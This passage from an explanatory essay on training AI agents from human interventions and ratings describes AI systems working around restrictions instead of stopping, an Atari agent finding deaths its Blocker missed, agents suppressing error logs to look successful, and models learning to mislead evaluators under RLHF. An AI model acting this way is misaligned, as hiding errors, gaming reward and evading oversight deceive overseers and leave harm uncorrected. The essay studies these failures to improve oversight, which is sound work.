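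The supervisor in this case was absent rather than mistaken, as in the experiments, but absence will probably become more common as companies run more agents. Anthropic's account of its other incidents also fits the concern about progress. The company said most of them involved "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Someone who steps in only when an agent gets stuck would see such an agent recover and carry on.

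### Harm that the researchers could not see either

Recognition rates in real supervision could be higher or lower than in these experiments. Some of the coding participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher, so the study may understate what people can do. But two out of every three tasks began with faulty code, and participants learned halfway through how they had done. One said the first results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". A supervisor whose agent is nearly always right has less reason to be suspicious, so the study may also overstate how often real supervisors would notice harm.

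The choice of faults matters at least as much. The success rate was one in 12 for one defect and nine in 12 for another, so a different set of six tasks could have produced a much higher or lower average. The 45 percent recognition rate and the 39 percent repair rate describe those particular defects.

Each study needs an answer key, and the key contains only what the researchers or their tools could identify. A larger study would not remove this deeper limit. Dissanayake and colleagues wrote their six silent defects, and Tang and colleagues took their 16 designs from an existing catalog. The scanner in the SWE-chat study applies rules written for known types of flaw. The robot study measures success at the task and does not measure harm. If the "correct" code in the first study had contained a flaw that nobody on the team recognized, a participant who accepted it would have been scored as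 right.

The overall recognition rate is therefore a mixture:

q = r × q₁ + (1 − r) × q₀

Here r is the share of harmful actions that the researchers can identify, q₁ is the rate at which supervisors recognize those actions, and q₀ is the rate at which they recognize the rest. Experiments with planted faults estimate q₁. Suppose that q₁ is 45 percent, as in the coding study, and q₀ is 10 percent. If the researchers can identify 80 percent of harmful actions, supervisors recognize 38 percent of them overall. If the researchers can identify only half, supervisors recognize about 28 percent overall.

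Nobody knows r for any of these settings. It is probably high for short Python functions, where the requirements fit on a page and a few tests can settle most questions. It is likely lower where experts disagree about what counts as good work, as they do about research, or where a model trained on people's approval has learned to make its mistakes convincing. In those settings, a study with planted faults could report a high recognition rate while supervisors missed most of the harm.

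## What a missing intervention tells the learner

A learner that knew its supervisor recognized only 45 percent of harmful actions could assume that there were more than twice as many harmful actions as interventions. This kind of correction works quite well for *random misses*, which are failures to intervene that are equally likely for every kind of harm, as when a supervisor looks away at arbitrary moments. It can fail for *systematic misses*, which are concentrated on particular kinds of harm, because the learner may have no evidence at all about the harms the supervisor tends to overlook.

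### Positive and unlabeled examples

Many other kinds of data have the same gap. A medical record lists only diagnosed diseases, so a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) gives the example of harmful content on social networks, where some profiles that nobody has reported also break the law. Researchers call the general problem *learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, or PU learning. A positive example has the property of interest, which in this case is harmfulness. An intervention labels an action as positive, and an action without one stays unlabeled.

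According to *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey by Bekker and Davis (2018), an example may be unlabeled because it is negative, or because it is positive and nobody labeled it. The crudest approach is to treat every unlabeled example as negative. Bekker and Davis write that this assumption obviously does not hold, although people often make it because it lets them apply standard methods. Saunders and colleagues made it when training their Blocker.

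PU learning normally assumes that nobody labels a negative example. Here that would mean supervisors never intervene on harmless actions, but real supervisors do, for instance when a robot stops making progress. The calculations below ignore such false alarms, so they make the learner's task look somewhat easier than it is.

### Correcting for random misses

Let x stand for everything the record shows about a situation and the action the agent took in it. Then

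P(intervene | x) = P(harmful | x) × q(x)

where q(x) is the recognition rate for harmful actions of that description. A classifier trained on the record estimates the left-hand side. The designers want P(harmful | x).

If misses are random, q(x) is the same number q everywhere. In that case the learner only has to divide, as Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed:

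P(harmful | x) = P(intervene | x) / q

Suppose a supervisor looks away half the time, at moments unrelated to what the agent is doing, and intervenes on 40 percent of the actions of a certain kind. Then 80 percent of those actions were harmful (40 percent divided by one half). Dividing every intervention rate by one half doesn't change their order, so a Blocker trained on this record would rank actions correctly by how likely they are to be harmful. It would only need a lower threshold, blocking an action when the predicted chance of an intervention exceeds 25 percent rather than 50.

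Elkan and Noto tried the idea on a specialist database of proteins, to find others that belonged in it. They had 2,453 listed proteins and 4,906 unlisted ones. They knew from earlier work that 348 of the unlisted ones belonged in the database. A classifier trained with all the true labels was 96.0 percent accurate. A version of their method that counts each unlisted protein as partly positive and partly negative was 95.7 percent accurate without the labels for those 348.

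They also found a way to estimate q from the record itself. If actions of some description are certain to be harmful, the supervisor's intervention rate on them is q. The designers can therefore estimate q by averaging the classifier's predictions for the interventions in a held-back part of the record. In the protein data, this estimate came within 0.15 percent of the value calculated from the true labels.

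All of this depends on the misses being random. Elkan and Noto write that progress is impossible without some assumption about which positive examples get labeled. Randomness is a plausible assumption for some of a supervisor's lapses, but not for most other misses. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, people caught some silent defects far more often than others.

### A worked example with two kinds of harm

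Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 200 are obviously harmful and 100 are subtly harmful. The supervisor recognizes 90 percent of the obvious harms and 2 percent of the subtle ones. On average the record looks like this:

| Kind of action | Number | q | Interventions | Silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously harmful | 200 | 0.9 | 180 | 20 |
| Subtly harmful | 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 98 |
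| Harmless | 9,700 | – | 0 | 9,700 |
| Total | 10,000 | – | 182 | 9,818 |

The supervisor stopped 182 of 300 harmful actions, so the average q is 0.607. Suppose also that the learner can tell the three kinds of action apart but doesn't know which are harmful, and that the designers know the average q and divide by it.

For the subtle kind, 0.02 / 0.607 gives 3.3 percent, so the learner estimates that about one in 30 of these actions is harmful, when all of them are. For the obvious kind, 0.9 / 0.607 gives 148 percent. The estimated total is still right, at 297 obvious harms plus 3 subtle ones, but the correction assigns nearly all the missing harm to the kind the supervisor was already catching.

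A probability of 148 percent is impossible, so the designers should realize that the misses were not random. They can see this only because they knew the average q from another source. If they instead estimate q from the record by averaging over interventions, they get 0.89, because 180 of the 182 interventions are obvious cases. Dividing by 0.89 makes the obvious kind 101 percent harmful, which looks like a rounding error, and the subtle kind 2.2 percent harmful. Nothing looks wrong, but the estimated total falls to 204 harmful actions, about 96 too few.

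Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, worked out how much a wrong recognition rate distorts what a model learns. For each harmful action, the distortion is proportional to

1 − q / q̂

where q is the true recognition rate for that action and q̂ is the one the designers assume. Treating silence as proof of safety amounts to setting q̂ to 1, which gives 0.98 for the subtle harms and 0.10 for the obvious ones. Setting q̂ to the average of 0.607 gives 0.97 and −0.48, where the minus sign means that the learner counts too much harm. The correction therefore does almost nothing for the subtle harms, and it makes the error on the obvious ones nearly five times as large.

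### Recognition rates for each kind of harm

If the designers knew the recognition rate q for each kind of harm, they could correct the estimate by counting each intervention as 1/q harmful actions, to include those the supervisor missed. In the example, 180 / 0.9 = 200 and 2 / 0.02 = 100, which are the true numbers of harmful actions. Bekker and colleagues prove that a learner that weights its data this way gets the right answer on average.

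The estimate for subtle harm is correct on average, but any single estimate can be far off because it depends on about two interventions. There is a 13 percent chance that the supervisor catches none of the 100 subtle harms, which makes the estimate zero. If the supervisor catches four, the estimate is 200. An error in q matters just as much. If the supervisor catches two, designers who believe that q is 0.04 when it is 0.02 will estimate 50 subtle harms.

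The record cannot be used to estimate q for each kind of harm either. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (Weng and Engelhard, 2026) explains the difficulty for medical studies that end before some patients are diagnosed. In the notation used here, P(harmful | x) and q(x) affect the data only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the fit unchanged, as does swapping them. If the supervisor intervenes on 2 percent of a certain kind of action, the record fits equally well whether 2 percent of those actions are harmful and the supervisor recognizes every one, or all of them are harmful and the supervisor recognizes one in 50.

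When the recognition rate q is zero for some kind of harm, the product is zero no matter how harmful the actions are. The record then looks exactly as it would if the actions were safe, and collecting more of the same data doesn't help. A rate of 2 percent is much better, since a long enough record would show that supervisors occasionally intervene on these actions. But if false alarms make the supervisor intervene on 2 percent of harmless actions too, harmful and harmless actions again look the same in the record.

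A good fit to the record of interventions is therefore weak evidence that a learner has understood harm. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) points out that one model fits perfectly by assuming that supervisors recognize everything and predicting only their interventions, and that no one wants this solution. A Blocker that imitates its supervisor flawlessly is a model of this kind.

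### Assumptions that might fill the gap

Designers can sometimes make progress by assuming that a supervisor's ability to recognize danger depends on only a few known features. Suppose a supervisor misses more dangers at night than by day, but at any given hour is equally likely to miss each kind. The designers can then split the intervention record by hour and correct each part separately, treating the misses within it as random.

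Weng and Engelhard tested this approach on simulated patients. Two features determined who had a condition, and two others determined how soon doctors would diagnose it, so half of the patients with the condition were still undiagnosed when the study ended. Methods that assumed diagnoses were missed at random did poorly. A method with the two diagnosis features specified in advance performed almost as well as a classifier trained on the true labels, but it failed completely when it could use all four features to predict both the condition and its diagnosis.

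When harm is subtle, the feature that makes an action harmful is often the same one that makes people overlook it. The scheduling function in the coding study was wrong only when one class ended exactly as another began, and hardly anyone noticed the error because it was limited to that case.

In their survey, Bekker and Davis describe another assumption, that positive examples are less likely to be labeled the more they look like negative ones. Doctors, for example, are less likely to diagnose a disease with few symptoms. If the recognition rate always rises with the probability of harm, ranking actions by how often supervisors intervene still puts them in the right order. The worked example breaks this assumption too, because both kinds of harmful action are certain to be harmful and differ only in how easily a person can see the harm.

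Designers could instead try to test whether the misses are random. Teisseyre and colleagues proposed such a test, which would work as follows for an intervention record:

1. Start from an estimate of how many actions were harmful.
2. Take all the interventions, and add the silent actions that most resemble them until the set reaches that number.
3. Label members of this set at random many times over, at the supervisor's average rate, and check whether the real interventions look like one of these random draws.

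If the designers in the example know that 300 actions were harmful, the test works well. Random labeling would produce about 121 interventions on obvious harms and 61 on subtle ones, far from the actual 180 and 2. But if they start from the mistaken estimate of 204, the set contains 200 obvious harms and only four subtle ones. Random labeling would then produce about 178 and 4, so close to 180 and 2 that the test would probably not detect a problem. Teisseyre and colleagues assume that the number of positive examples is known, though they say it usually has to be estimated in practice.

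The test also can't help when recognition depends on something the record leaves out, such as which window the supervisor had open. Teisseyre and colleagues consider modeling impossible then unless the missing variables become available.

### Auditing the silent steps

The direct remedy is to collect different data. The designers can have someone examine a random sample of the steps where no one intervened, which is a version of what Bekker and Davis suggest for finding the share of positive examples.

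In the worked example, 118 of the 9,818 silent steps (1.2 percent) are harmful. An audit of 500 silent steps would find about six harmful ones, five subtle and one obvious. Scaling six up from 500 steps to 9,818 gives 118 missed harms, which with the 182 interventions makes 300 harms in total. The audit also shows what kind of harm the supervisor is missing, and so gives a rough value of q for each kind. It would raise the number of known subtle harms from two to seven, and the learner can train on all of them.

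Such audits would find six on average, and about 95 percent of them would find between two and 11. The estimate of missed harm could therefore range from roughly 40 to 220. Even from the low end, the designers could conclude that a missing intervention did not mean an action was safe. The chance that the audit would find nothing is only about one in 400.

These numbers hold only if the auditor recognizes every harmful step. If the auditor has the same recognition rates as the supervisor, the audit finds about one harmful step instead of six, and that one is probably obvious. The designers would then conclude that the supervisor had missed about 20 harms rather than 118. Such an audit could be worse than none, because its result looks like independent confirmation. An auditor has some advantages over a supervisor, such as more time and no need to keep up with the agent, but these help mainly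 with lapses and some subtle harms.

Random audits are also inefficient for finding rare catastrophes. If one silent step in 100,000 is harmful, roughly the rate at which the trained Pong agent attempted catastrophes, an auditor must check about 300,000 silent steps for a 95 percent chance of finding a harmful one. Auditing a few hundred steps can show that a supervisor regularly misses some kind of harm, but it can't rule out a rare catastrophe.

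### Policies that avoid every intervention

An agent trained to avoid interventions has the same problem on a larger scale, because many policies may avoid them equally well. Pronovost and colleagues describe these policies geometrically.

They represent a policy by d(s, a), the share of its time that it spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The supervisor is a function φ(s, a), the probability of an intervention at each such pair. A policy's intervention rate is then

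I(d) = Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

If the agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, the possible values of d form a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. I(d) is linear, so the policies with the lowest intervention rate make up one face of this solid. If the best policy always takes one particular action in each state, and the supervisor intervenes whenever the agent does anything else, the face is a single corner containing only the best policy. If the supervisor intervenes on just one bad action in one state, the face contains many policies, including very poor ones.

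Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest possible value of

Σ (d(s, a) − d′(s, a)) × r\*(s, a)

where d and d′ are any two policies on the face and r\* is the true reward, which the learner doesn't know. This is the biggest difference in true performance between two policies that avoid interventions equally well. A small value means an informative supervisor. If the value is at most ε, the learner can choose any policy on the face and do at most ε worse than the best one there.

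When the value is large, the learner needs a rule for choosing among the policies, and Pronovost and colleagues prove that no rule works for every reward. Suppose a rule picks one policy from a face that contains at least two. Any other policy on the face must take some action in some state more or less often than the chosen policy does. Let the true reward be zero everywhere except for that action in that state, where it is +1 if the other policy takes the action more often and −1 if it takes it less often. The other policy then scores higher, so the rule picked the wrong one.

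The result implies that the choice between rules has to depend on information other than the interventions, though some rules may still work better than others in practice. In the case of safety, if a harmful policy and a harmless one both avoid every intervention, the interventions give the learner no reason to prefer either.

RIFT (residual intervention fine-tuning), the method that Pronovost and colleagues propose, takes the extra information from the prior policy, which in most of their experiments came from copying demonstrations. RIFT looks for the policy π that maximizes the expected value of

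Σ γ^t × [ −φ(s_t, a_t) − ω × D(π(s_t), π₀(s_t)) ]

Here π₀ is the prior policy, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two policies differ in a given state, and ω sets the weight given to that difference. When ω is very small, the agent gives priority to avoiding interventions and, among the policies that do so, favors those close to the prior policy. RLIF learns only from the penalty for interventions, so it can choose among those policies only by a built-in preference for varied actions.

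RIFT therefore depends on the quality of the prior policy. Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior policy only on interventions. It succeeded a little under half the time, and RIFT hardly changed that rate. By the same reasoning, if the prior policy already does something harmful and the supervisor never stops it, nothing in RIFT's training discourages that behavior.

### Tests on a simulated lander

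Most of the detailed tests used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent has to bring a craft down safely. The supervisor was a program that had already learned to land. It stopped the craft whenever the agent's action was worse than its own choice by more than a set amount. Pronovost and colleagues then degraded this supervisor in several ways and measured how often the trained agents landed successfully:

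| Change to the supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62–0.66 | 0.99 |
| Misses 80% of bad steps at random | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Misses 99% of bad steps at random | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Intervenes 20 steps late | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Intervenes 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| False alarms in 99% of flights | 0.59 | 0.61 |

RLIF's results varied so much from run to run that only large differences mean much. For instance, its success rate didn't fall steadily as more interventions were missed, and it was 0.53 when 95 percent were missed.

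Three things make RIFT's success with 99 percent misses less surprising. The misses shrink the average penalty for a bad step from −1 to −0.01, but the penalty applies to the same steps as before, so the same policies still have the fewest interventions. The supervisor also has a 1 percent chance of intervening at each bad step, so a craft that stays in trouble for 100 steps has a 63 percent chance of being stopped, whereas a single harmful act, such as submitting a false tip, gives the supervisor only one chance. Finally, the prior policy contributes to the result, since RIFT would reproduce it if there were no interventions.

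Every late intervention arrived, because the simulation placed it on the last step if the flight finished before it was due. The delay test therefore covers slow reactions, but not harm that appears only after the flight ends. False alarms hurt RIFT more than misses did because each false alarm ended the flight, so the agent saw less of what came afterward.

Pronovost and colleagues also tried supervisors that followed simple rules and watched only a few of the craft's measurements. The rule against fast descents near the ground had taught RLIF agents never to land, but the RIFT agents trained under it did land. When the rule covered only horizontal measurements, some RIFT agents crashed into the ground.

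RIFT copes with a supervisor who misses 99 percent of errors at random, but it crashes when the misses are systematic, even if the supervisor reliably enforces a rule. The random supervisor still penalizes a dangerous descent now and then, because q is 0.01 for every kind of error, whereas a supervisor who looks only at horizontal measurements never penalizes one, because q for that kind of error is zero. Crashing straight down then counts as avoiding interventions, and further training under the same supervisor would not change that.

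By this logic an agent could learn to avoid even the subtle harms in the worked example, where q is 0.02, but the conditions are demanding. The agent would commit about 50 subtle harms for each intervention, and it might need many interventions before the penalty stood out from chance. For comparison, the lander agents trained for 2.5 million steps. Supervisors would also have to intervene on harmless actions at a lower rate than on the subtle harms. If the agent also earns a reward for its task, its gain from the harmful action may exceed the average penalty of 0.02.

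When a supervisor does react, RIFT can learn behavior that the prior policy lacked. In one test, the rule forbade part of the expert's own descent. The agents learned to descend more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and some circled back for a second attempt when the first failed.

Agents can also learn to avoid interventions that carry no penalty. In another test, Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty to zero but had the learning algorithm treat each intervention as the end of the episode. The agents still avoided interventions and their success rate collapsed, because ending an episode early cuts off any later reward. RIFT therefore treats an intervention as a pause in the data and keeps estimating what would have followed.

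The supervisor in all of these tests was a program. Pronovost and colleagues explain that it is hard to control precisely how human supervisors intervene, and they leave trials with people to future work. A program was the right choice for testing the theory, but the misses in the table were random because the researchers made them so. In their simulations of RLIF, Luo and colleagues likewise used a supervisor that intervened on about 95 percent of the steps that called for it and skipped the rest at random. In the coding study, where the supervisors were people, the misses were concentrated on particular defects. RIFT's result with 99 percent random misses is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with human supervisors.

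## How training favors harm that goes unnoticed

A record of interventions describes an agent at one point in its training, but the agent changes as it learns from the record. An agent that learns to avoid interventions will stop taking the harmful actions its supervisor notices. The agent may replace them with safe actions or with harmful ones that the supervisor doesn't notice, depending on which earn more reward.

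### When a harmful habit stays, grows or shrinks

Training strengthens a habit if the agent earns more with it than without it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived this condition for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. The direction of change depends on the covariance between the habit and the learned reward, measured on the model's behavior before this training. For a habit that is either present or absent in each response, the covariance is

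p × (1 − p) × (R₁ − R₀)

where p is how often the model shows the habit, R₁ is the average reward when it does and R₀ the average reward when it doesn't. The habit starts to grow if R₁ is higher than R₀ and starts to shrink if it is lower.

A similar comparison applies to an agent that pays a penalty c for each intervention. A harmful action that earns g for the task is worth g − c × q on average, where q is the recognition rate for that kind of harm. A harmless action that earns h is worth h − c × f, where f is how often the supervisor wrongly intervenes on it. When q is low, training can have three results:

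- The harmful habit stays as it was if it earns about as much as the alternatives, or if the training method ignores the steps at which nobody intervened.
- The habit grows if g − c × q is higher than the value of the alternatives, so that the habit pays and the supervisor rarely penalizes it.
- The agent gives up harmless behavior if h − c × f is lower than the value of some alternative, because the behavior looks bad to the supervisor.

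For example, an agent that saves customers' details in an unprotected file may gain nothing by it. If nobody notices, training does not discourage the behavior, and a method such as RIFT, which keeps the agent close to its prior policy, would tend to preserve it.

An agent can learn a harmful habit even when it gets no reward for the task. In RLIF, Luo and colleagues train an agent only to minimize interventions, so g and h are both zero. Training then favors a harmful action over a harmless one whenever q is lower than f, which means the supervisor interrupts the harmful action less often. This could easily happen with supervisors who intervene when progress stalls, if the harmful action is quick and the harmless one is slow.

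### A worked example

Consider again the supervisor who recognizes 90 percent of obvious harms and 2 percent of subtle ones. Suppose a harmful shortcut of either kind earns the agent a task reward of 0.3, a safe action earns 0.1, and each intervention subtracts 1.

| Action | Task reward | Average penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious harmful shortcut | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Subtle harmful shortcut | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
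| Safe action | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The agent learns to avoid the obvious shortcut and to take the subtle one whenever it can. If the subtle shortcut is available on 40 percent of steps, training changes the agent's behavior as follows:

| Share of all steps | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously harmful actions | 2% | 0% |
| Subtly harmful actions | 1% | 40% |
| All harmful actions | 3% | 40% |
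| Interventions | 1.82% | 0.8% |
| Harmful actions that nobody stops | 1.18% | 39.2% |

Interventions fall by more than half while harmful actions become 13 times as common. Even if the subtle shortcut were available on 90 percent of steps, the intervention rate would end at 1.8 percent, slightly below where it started. The rate would also fall if the agent switched to safe actions. A falling intervention rate is therefore evidence of safety only if the designers have some other reason to think the recognition rate held steady. Here the average recognition rate drops from 61 percent to 2 percent, although the supervisor is as attentive as before.

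A larger penalty helps only up to a point. The penalty would have to exceed 10 to make the subtle shortcut worth less than the safe action, and no penalty would be large enough if q were zero. With a penalty of 10, a useful and harmless action that earns 0.3 would lose all its value if the supervisor wrongly intervened on it 3 percent of the time.

The example is pessimistic in one respect, because it keeps q fixed. The supervisor stops two subtle harms in 10,000 steps before training and 80 afterward, and might learn to recognize the pattern from so many more cases. Someone who read the interventions instead of counting them would also see that they had changed from almost entirely obvious harms to entirely subtle ones.

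### Harmless behavior that looks bad

Suppose the same agent could double-check its work before moving on, which earns 0.2. If double-checking looks like stalling and the supervisor intervenes 15 percent of the time, its value falls to 0.05, and the agent drops it in favor of the ordinary safe action. The human supervisors studied by Teegavarapu and colleagues tended to take over after progress had stalled, so training may be particularly likely to discourage careful behavior.

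Current robot training uses penalties much like the one in the example. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, keep a pretrained policy fixed and train a second policy to correct it. When a human takes over, the method lowers the reward of each of the last few steps before the takeover:

new reward = old reward − λ × ρ^i

Here i is the number of steps back from the takeover, starting at 0, λ is the penalty at i = 0, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the factor by which the penalty shrinks with each step back. With λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the last three steps, counting back, are penalized 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. The penalty shrinks because earlier steps are less likely to have caused the problem. On a real robot arm, the penalties made training substantially more efficient.

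The formula cannot distinguish a dangerous step from a harmless pause that the operator mistook for failure. Iavorskaia and colleagues also keep the penalties small, so that they don't outweigh the reward for success, and apply them only to the first few takeovers in each attempt. Both choices make sense for learning a task, but they allow a behavior to provoke a takeover and still earn reward overall.

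In one of their tasks, a robot has to fit a lid into an opening. The robot could push the lid straight through, which might damage the parts, so the researchers count this as a failure. If they had not thought of that shortcut, the robot might have earned the full task reward for taking it, and only an operator who saw the danger could have discouraged it.

Teegavarapu and colleagues take the opposite approach and add a bonus to the steps that the human controls. With a single value function, this bonus would spread back to the mistakes that led to the takeover, and the robot would learn to make those mistakes. They prevent this by estimating future rewards with a second value function, trained on the task reward alone.

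### Dying for points in Road Runner

The best-known case of an agent benefiting from a harm its overseer missed comes from the video game Road Runner. The player is a bird that runs from a coyote and scores points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. Saunders and colleagues defined losing a life on the first level, where the bird can easily avoid the coyote by running away, as a catastrophe.

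The game's scoring favored the catastrophe because if the bird dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where an agent earns more than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. Earlier researchers had seen agents discover this trick. A human player would not get stuck repeating the level, but the agent steadily earned points this way.

A human supervised the first 4.5 hours of training, and then a Blocker took over. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of the trick, and deaths stayed rare apart from a few spikes. The agent scored less during those spikes, so it was not yet gaining from the deaths. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent now ran along the very top of the screen to the right corner, where it waited for the coyote to kill it.

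Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed because this position looked so different from the others. They describe the agent as searching at random for inputs that fool the Blocker. The agent tried many things over millions of frames, and training reinforced a way of dying that earned points and went unblocked, without the agent needing a plan to deceive. The size of the penalty made no difference here, because a penalty works only if the overseer recognizes the catastrophe. This is true even of the penalty in a comparison run, which Saunders and colleagues had set higher than anything the agent could earn in an episode.

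The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the Blocker, with these results:

| Oversight | Deaths per frame |
|---|---|
| None | 0.005 |
| Early Blocker | 0.002 |
| Blocker trained on corrected labels | 0.0001 |

The correction cut deaths by a factor of 20, to one per 10,000 frames. At that rate, another 16 million frames would still bring 1,600 deaths.

The Blocker failed to recognize a death in an unfamiliar place, which anyone watching the screen would have seen. The supervisors had also labeled some frames wrongly. The experiment doesn't show how much each error contributed. Saunders and colleagues blame the unfamiliar position for the failure, but their fix was to correct the labels, and they don't report whether the wrong labels were related to that position.

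For unfamiliar situations, Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back as the agent's behavior changes, or whenever it approaches a state that wasn't in the Blocker's training data. To find wrong labels, they reviewed whole episodes and looked for frames where the Blocker's prediction differed from the label it was given. This can expose scattered mistakes, because a classifier trained on mostly correct labels will predict the right label where the supervisor occasionally gave a wrong one. But if the supervisor mislabels the same kind of harm every time, the classifier learns the error and its predictions match the wrong labels.

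### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

Language models mostly learn from ratings instead of takeovers, and the people who rate them often can't see everything the model did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Leon Lang and colleagues work out what RLHF then rewards. Suppose an agent's work is a sequence of events s with true value G(s), but the evaluator sees only O(s), such as a log file. The evaluator judges the work by what they believe happened:

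G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The sum runs over every sequence s′ that the evaluator considers possible, and B is the probability the evaluator gives s′ after reading the log. Even with unlimited ratings, ordinary RLHF trains the agent to maximize the average of G_obs, which is how good the work looks, instead of the average of G.

The evaluator can err in either direction. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which they overestimate the agent's work, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Lang and colleagues compare an agent trained on ratings with the best possible agent, and define two failures:

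- In *deceptive inflation*, the trained agent looks better than the best agent, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- In *overjustification*, the trained agent performs worse than the best agent, and the evaluator underestimates it less. The agent has sacrificed real performance to make its work visible.

They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the best-looking agent isn't the best and the best agent isn't the best-looking. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. How good an agent looks, minus how good it is, equals E⁺ − E⁻. The best-looking agent looks better than the best agent but performs worse, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means that its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification, or both.

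In their first example, an agent has to install a driver and then CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. The agent can add a command that discards error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log is the same with or without that command. If the CUDA installation fails and the agent has discarded the error messages, the log contains nothing about CUDA, so the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid an error or never tried to install it.

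Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden one −6 because it is harder to repair, and not trying is worth 0. An evaluator who sees no error in the log and puts the chance of a hidden one at 10 percent rates the agent at −0.6, so hiding the error raises the agent's rating even though it makes the outcome worse. Hiding stops raising the rating only when the evaluator puts that chance at five in six or higher. In simulations with their own numbers, Lang and colleagues found that the agent switched behavior exactly where their theory predicted.

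Suspicion also has drawbacks. In the second example, the agent has to install NumPy, a numerical package. A successful installation normally prints nothing, but the agent can choose a verbose setting that produces a long log, which the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator tends to take an empty log as a sign that the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to produce the long log. If the evaluator trusts an empty log too much, the agent learns to skip the installation, because the empty log looks like success.

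Both failures can also occur when an agent learns from interventions. The agent may hide errors more often because doing so is rewarded and nobody sees the harm, and it may give up the quiet installation, which is harmless, because it looks bad.

Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF went wrong, this produced the best behavior in three, though they attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the agent went on hiding errors. A successful installation looked the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the algorithm could not infer from the ratings how the evaluator valued the difference.

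### Experiments with convincing wrong answers

The most widely discussed experiment on this question comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which trained small models on two tasks and had people judge the results. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to judge the answer. In the second, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

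For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

People approved of the models' work more often after training, by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The false-approval rate is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, and Wen and colleagues measured it on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

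| Task and reward | Before | After | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The two false-approval rates rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, which Wen and colleagues write as percent. In relative terms, both rose by about 60 percent.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program misled evaluators even though it passed only 27 percent of the full test set. The untrained model's version passed 58 percent but had an error that was easy to find.

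In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after reviewing the experiment's code. They found that in the reading task the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether the answer was right. The model being trained saw only the start of each passage. By GPT-4o's assessment, the missing text made 86 to 88 percent of the questions unanswerable. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

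Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward. They used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and showed the full passage to both the trained model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall, so the missing text probably does not fully explain the original result. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They report that Wen's team considers the limited information a deliberate part of the design, because real evaluators also lack time to check everything.

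The original experiment is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF with a well-informed reward model. It is better evidence about training when the source of the reward can't check the answer, like a supervisor who never sees the evidence. The two experiments fit the condition that Shapira and colleagues derived. The model can gain only by being more persuasive when the reward doesn't depend on correctness, but if the model and the reward model both have the passage, correct answers can earn more reward and the model learns to give them.

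Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in deployed systems that optimized for users' reactions. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the study measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

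Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from growing. This works because developers know what to look for, but they could not write such a penalty for a harm that nobody has identified.

### How far ratings resemble interventions

A person can't give a low rating or intervene in response to a harm they don't recognize. Ratings also usually pass through a reward model that imitates the person, and interventions sometimes pass through a Blocker that does the same. The agent can find these models' mistakes as well as the person's.

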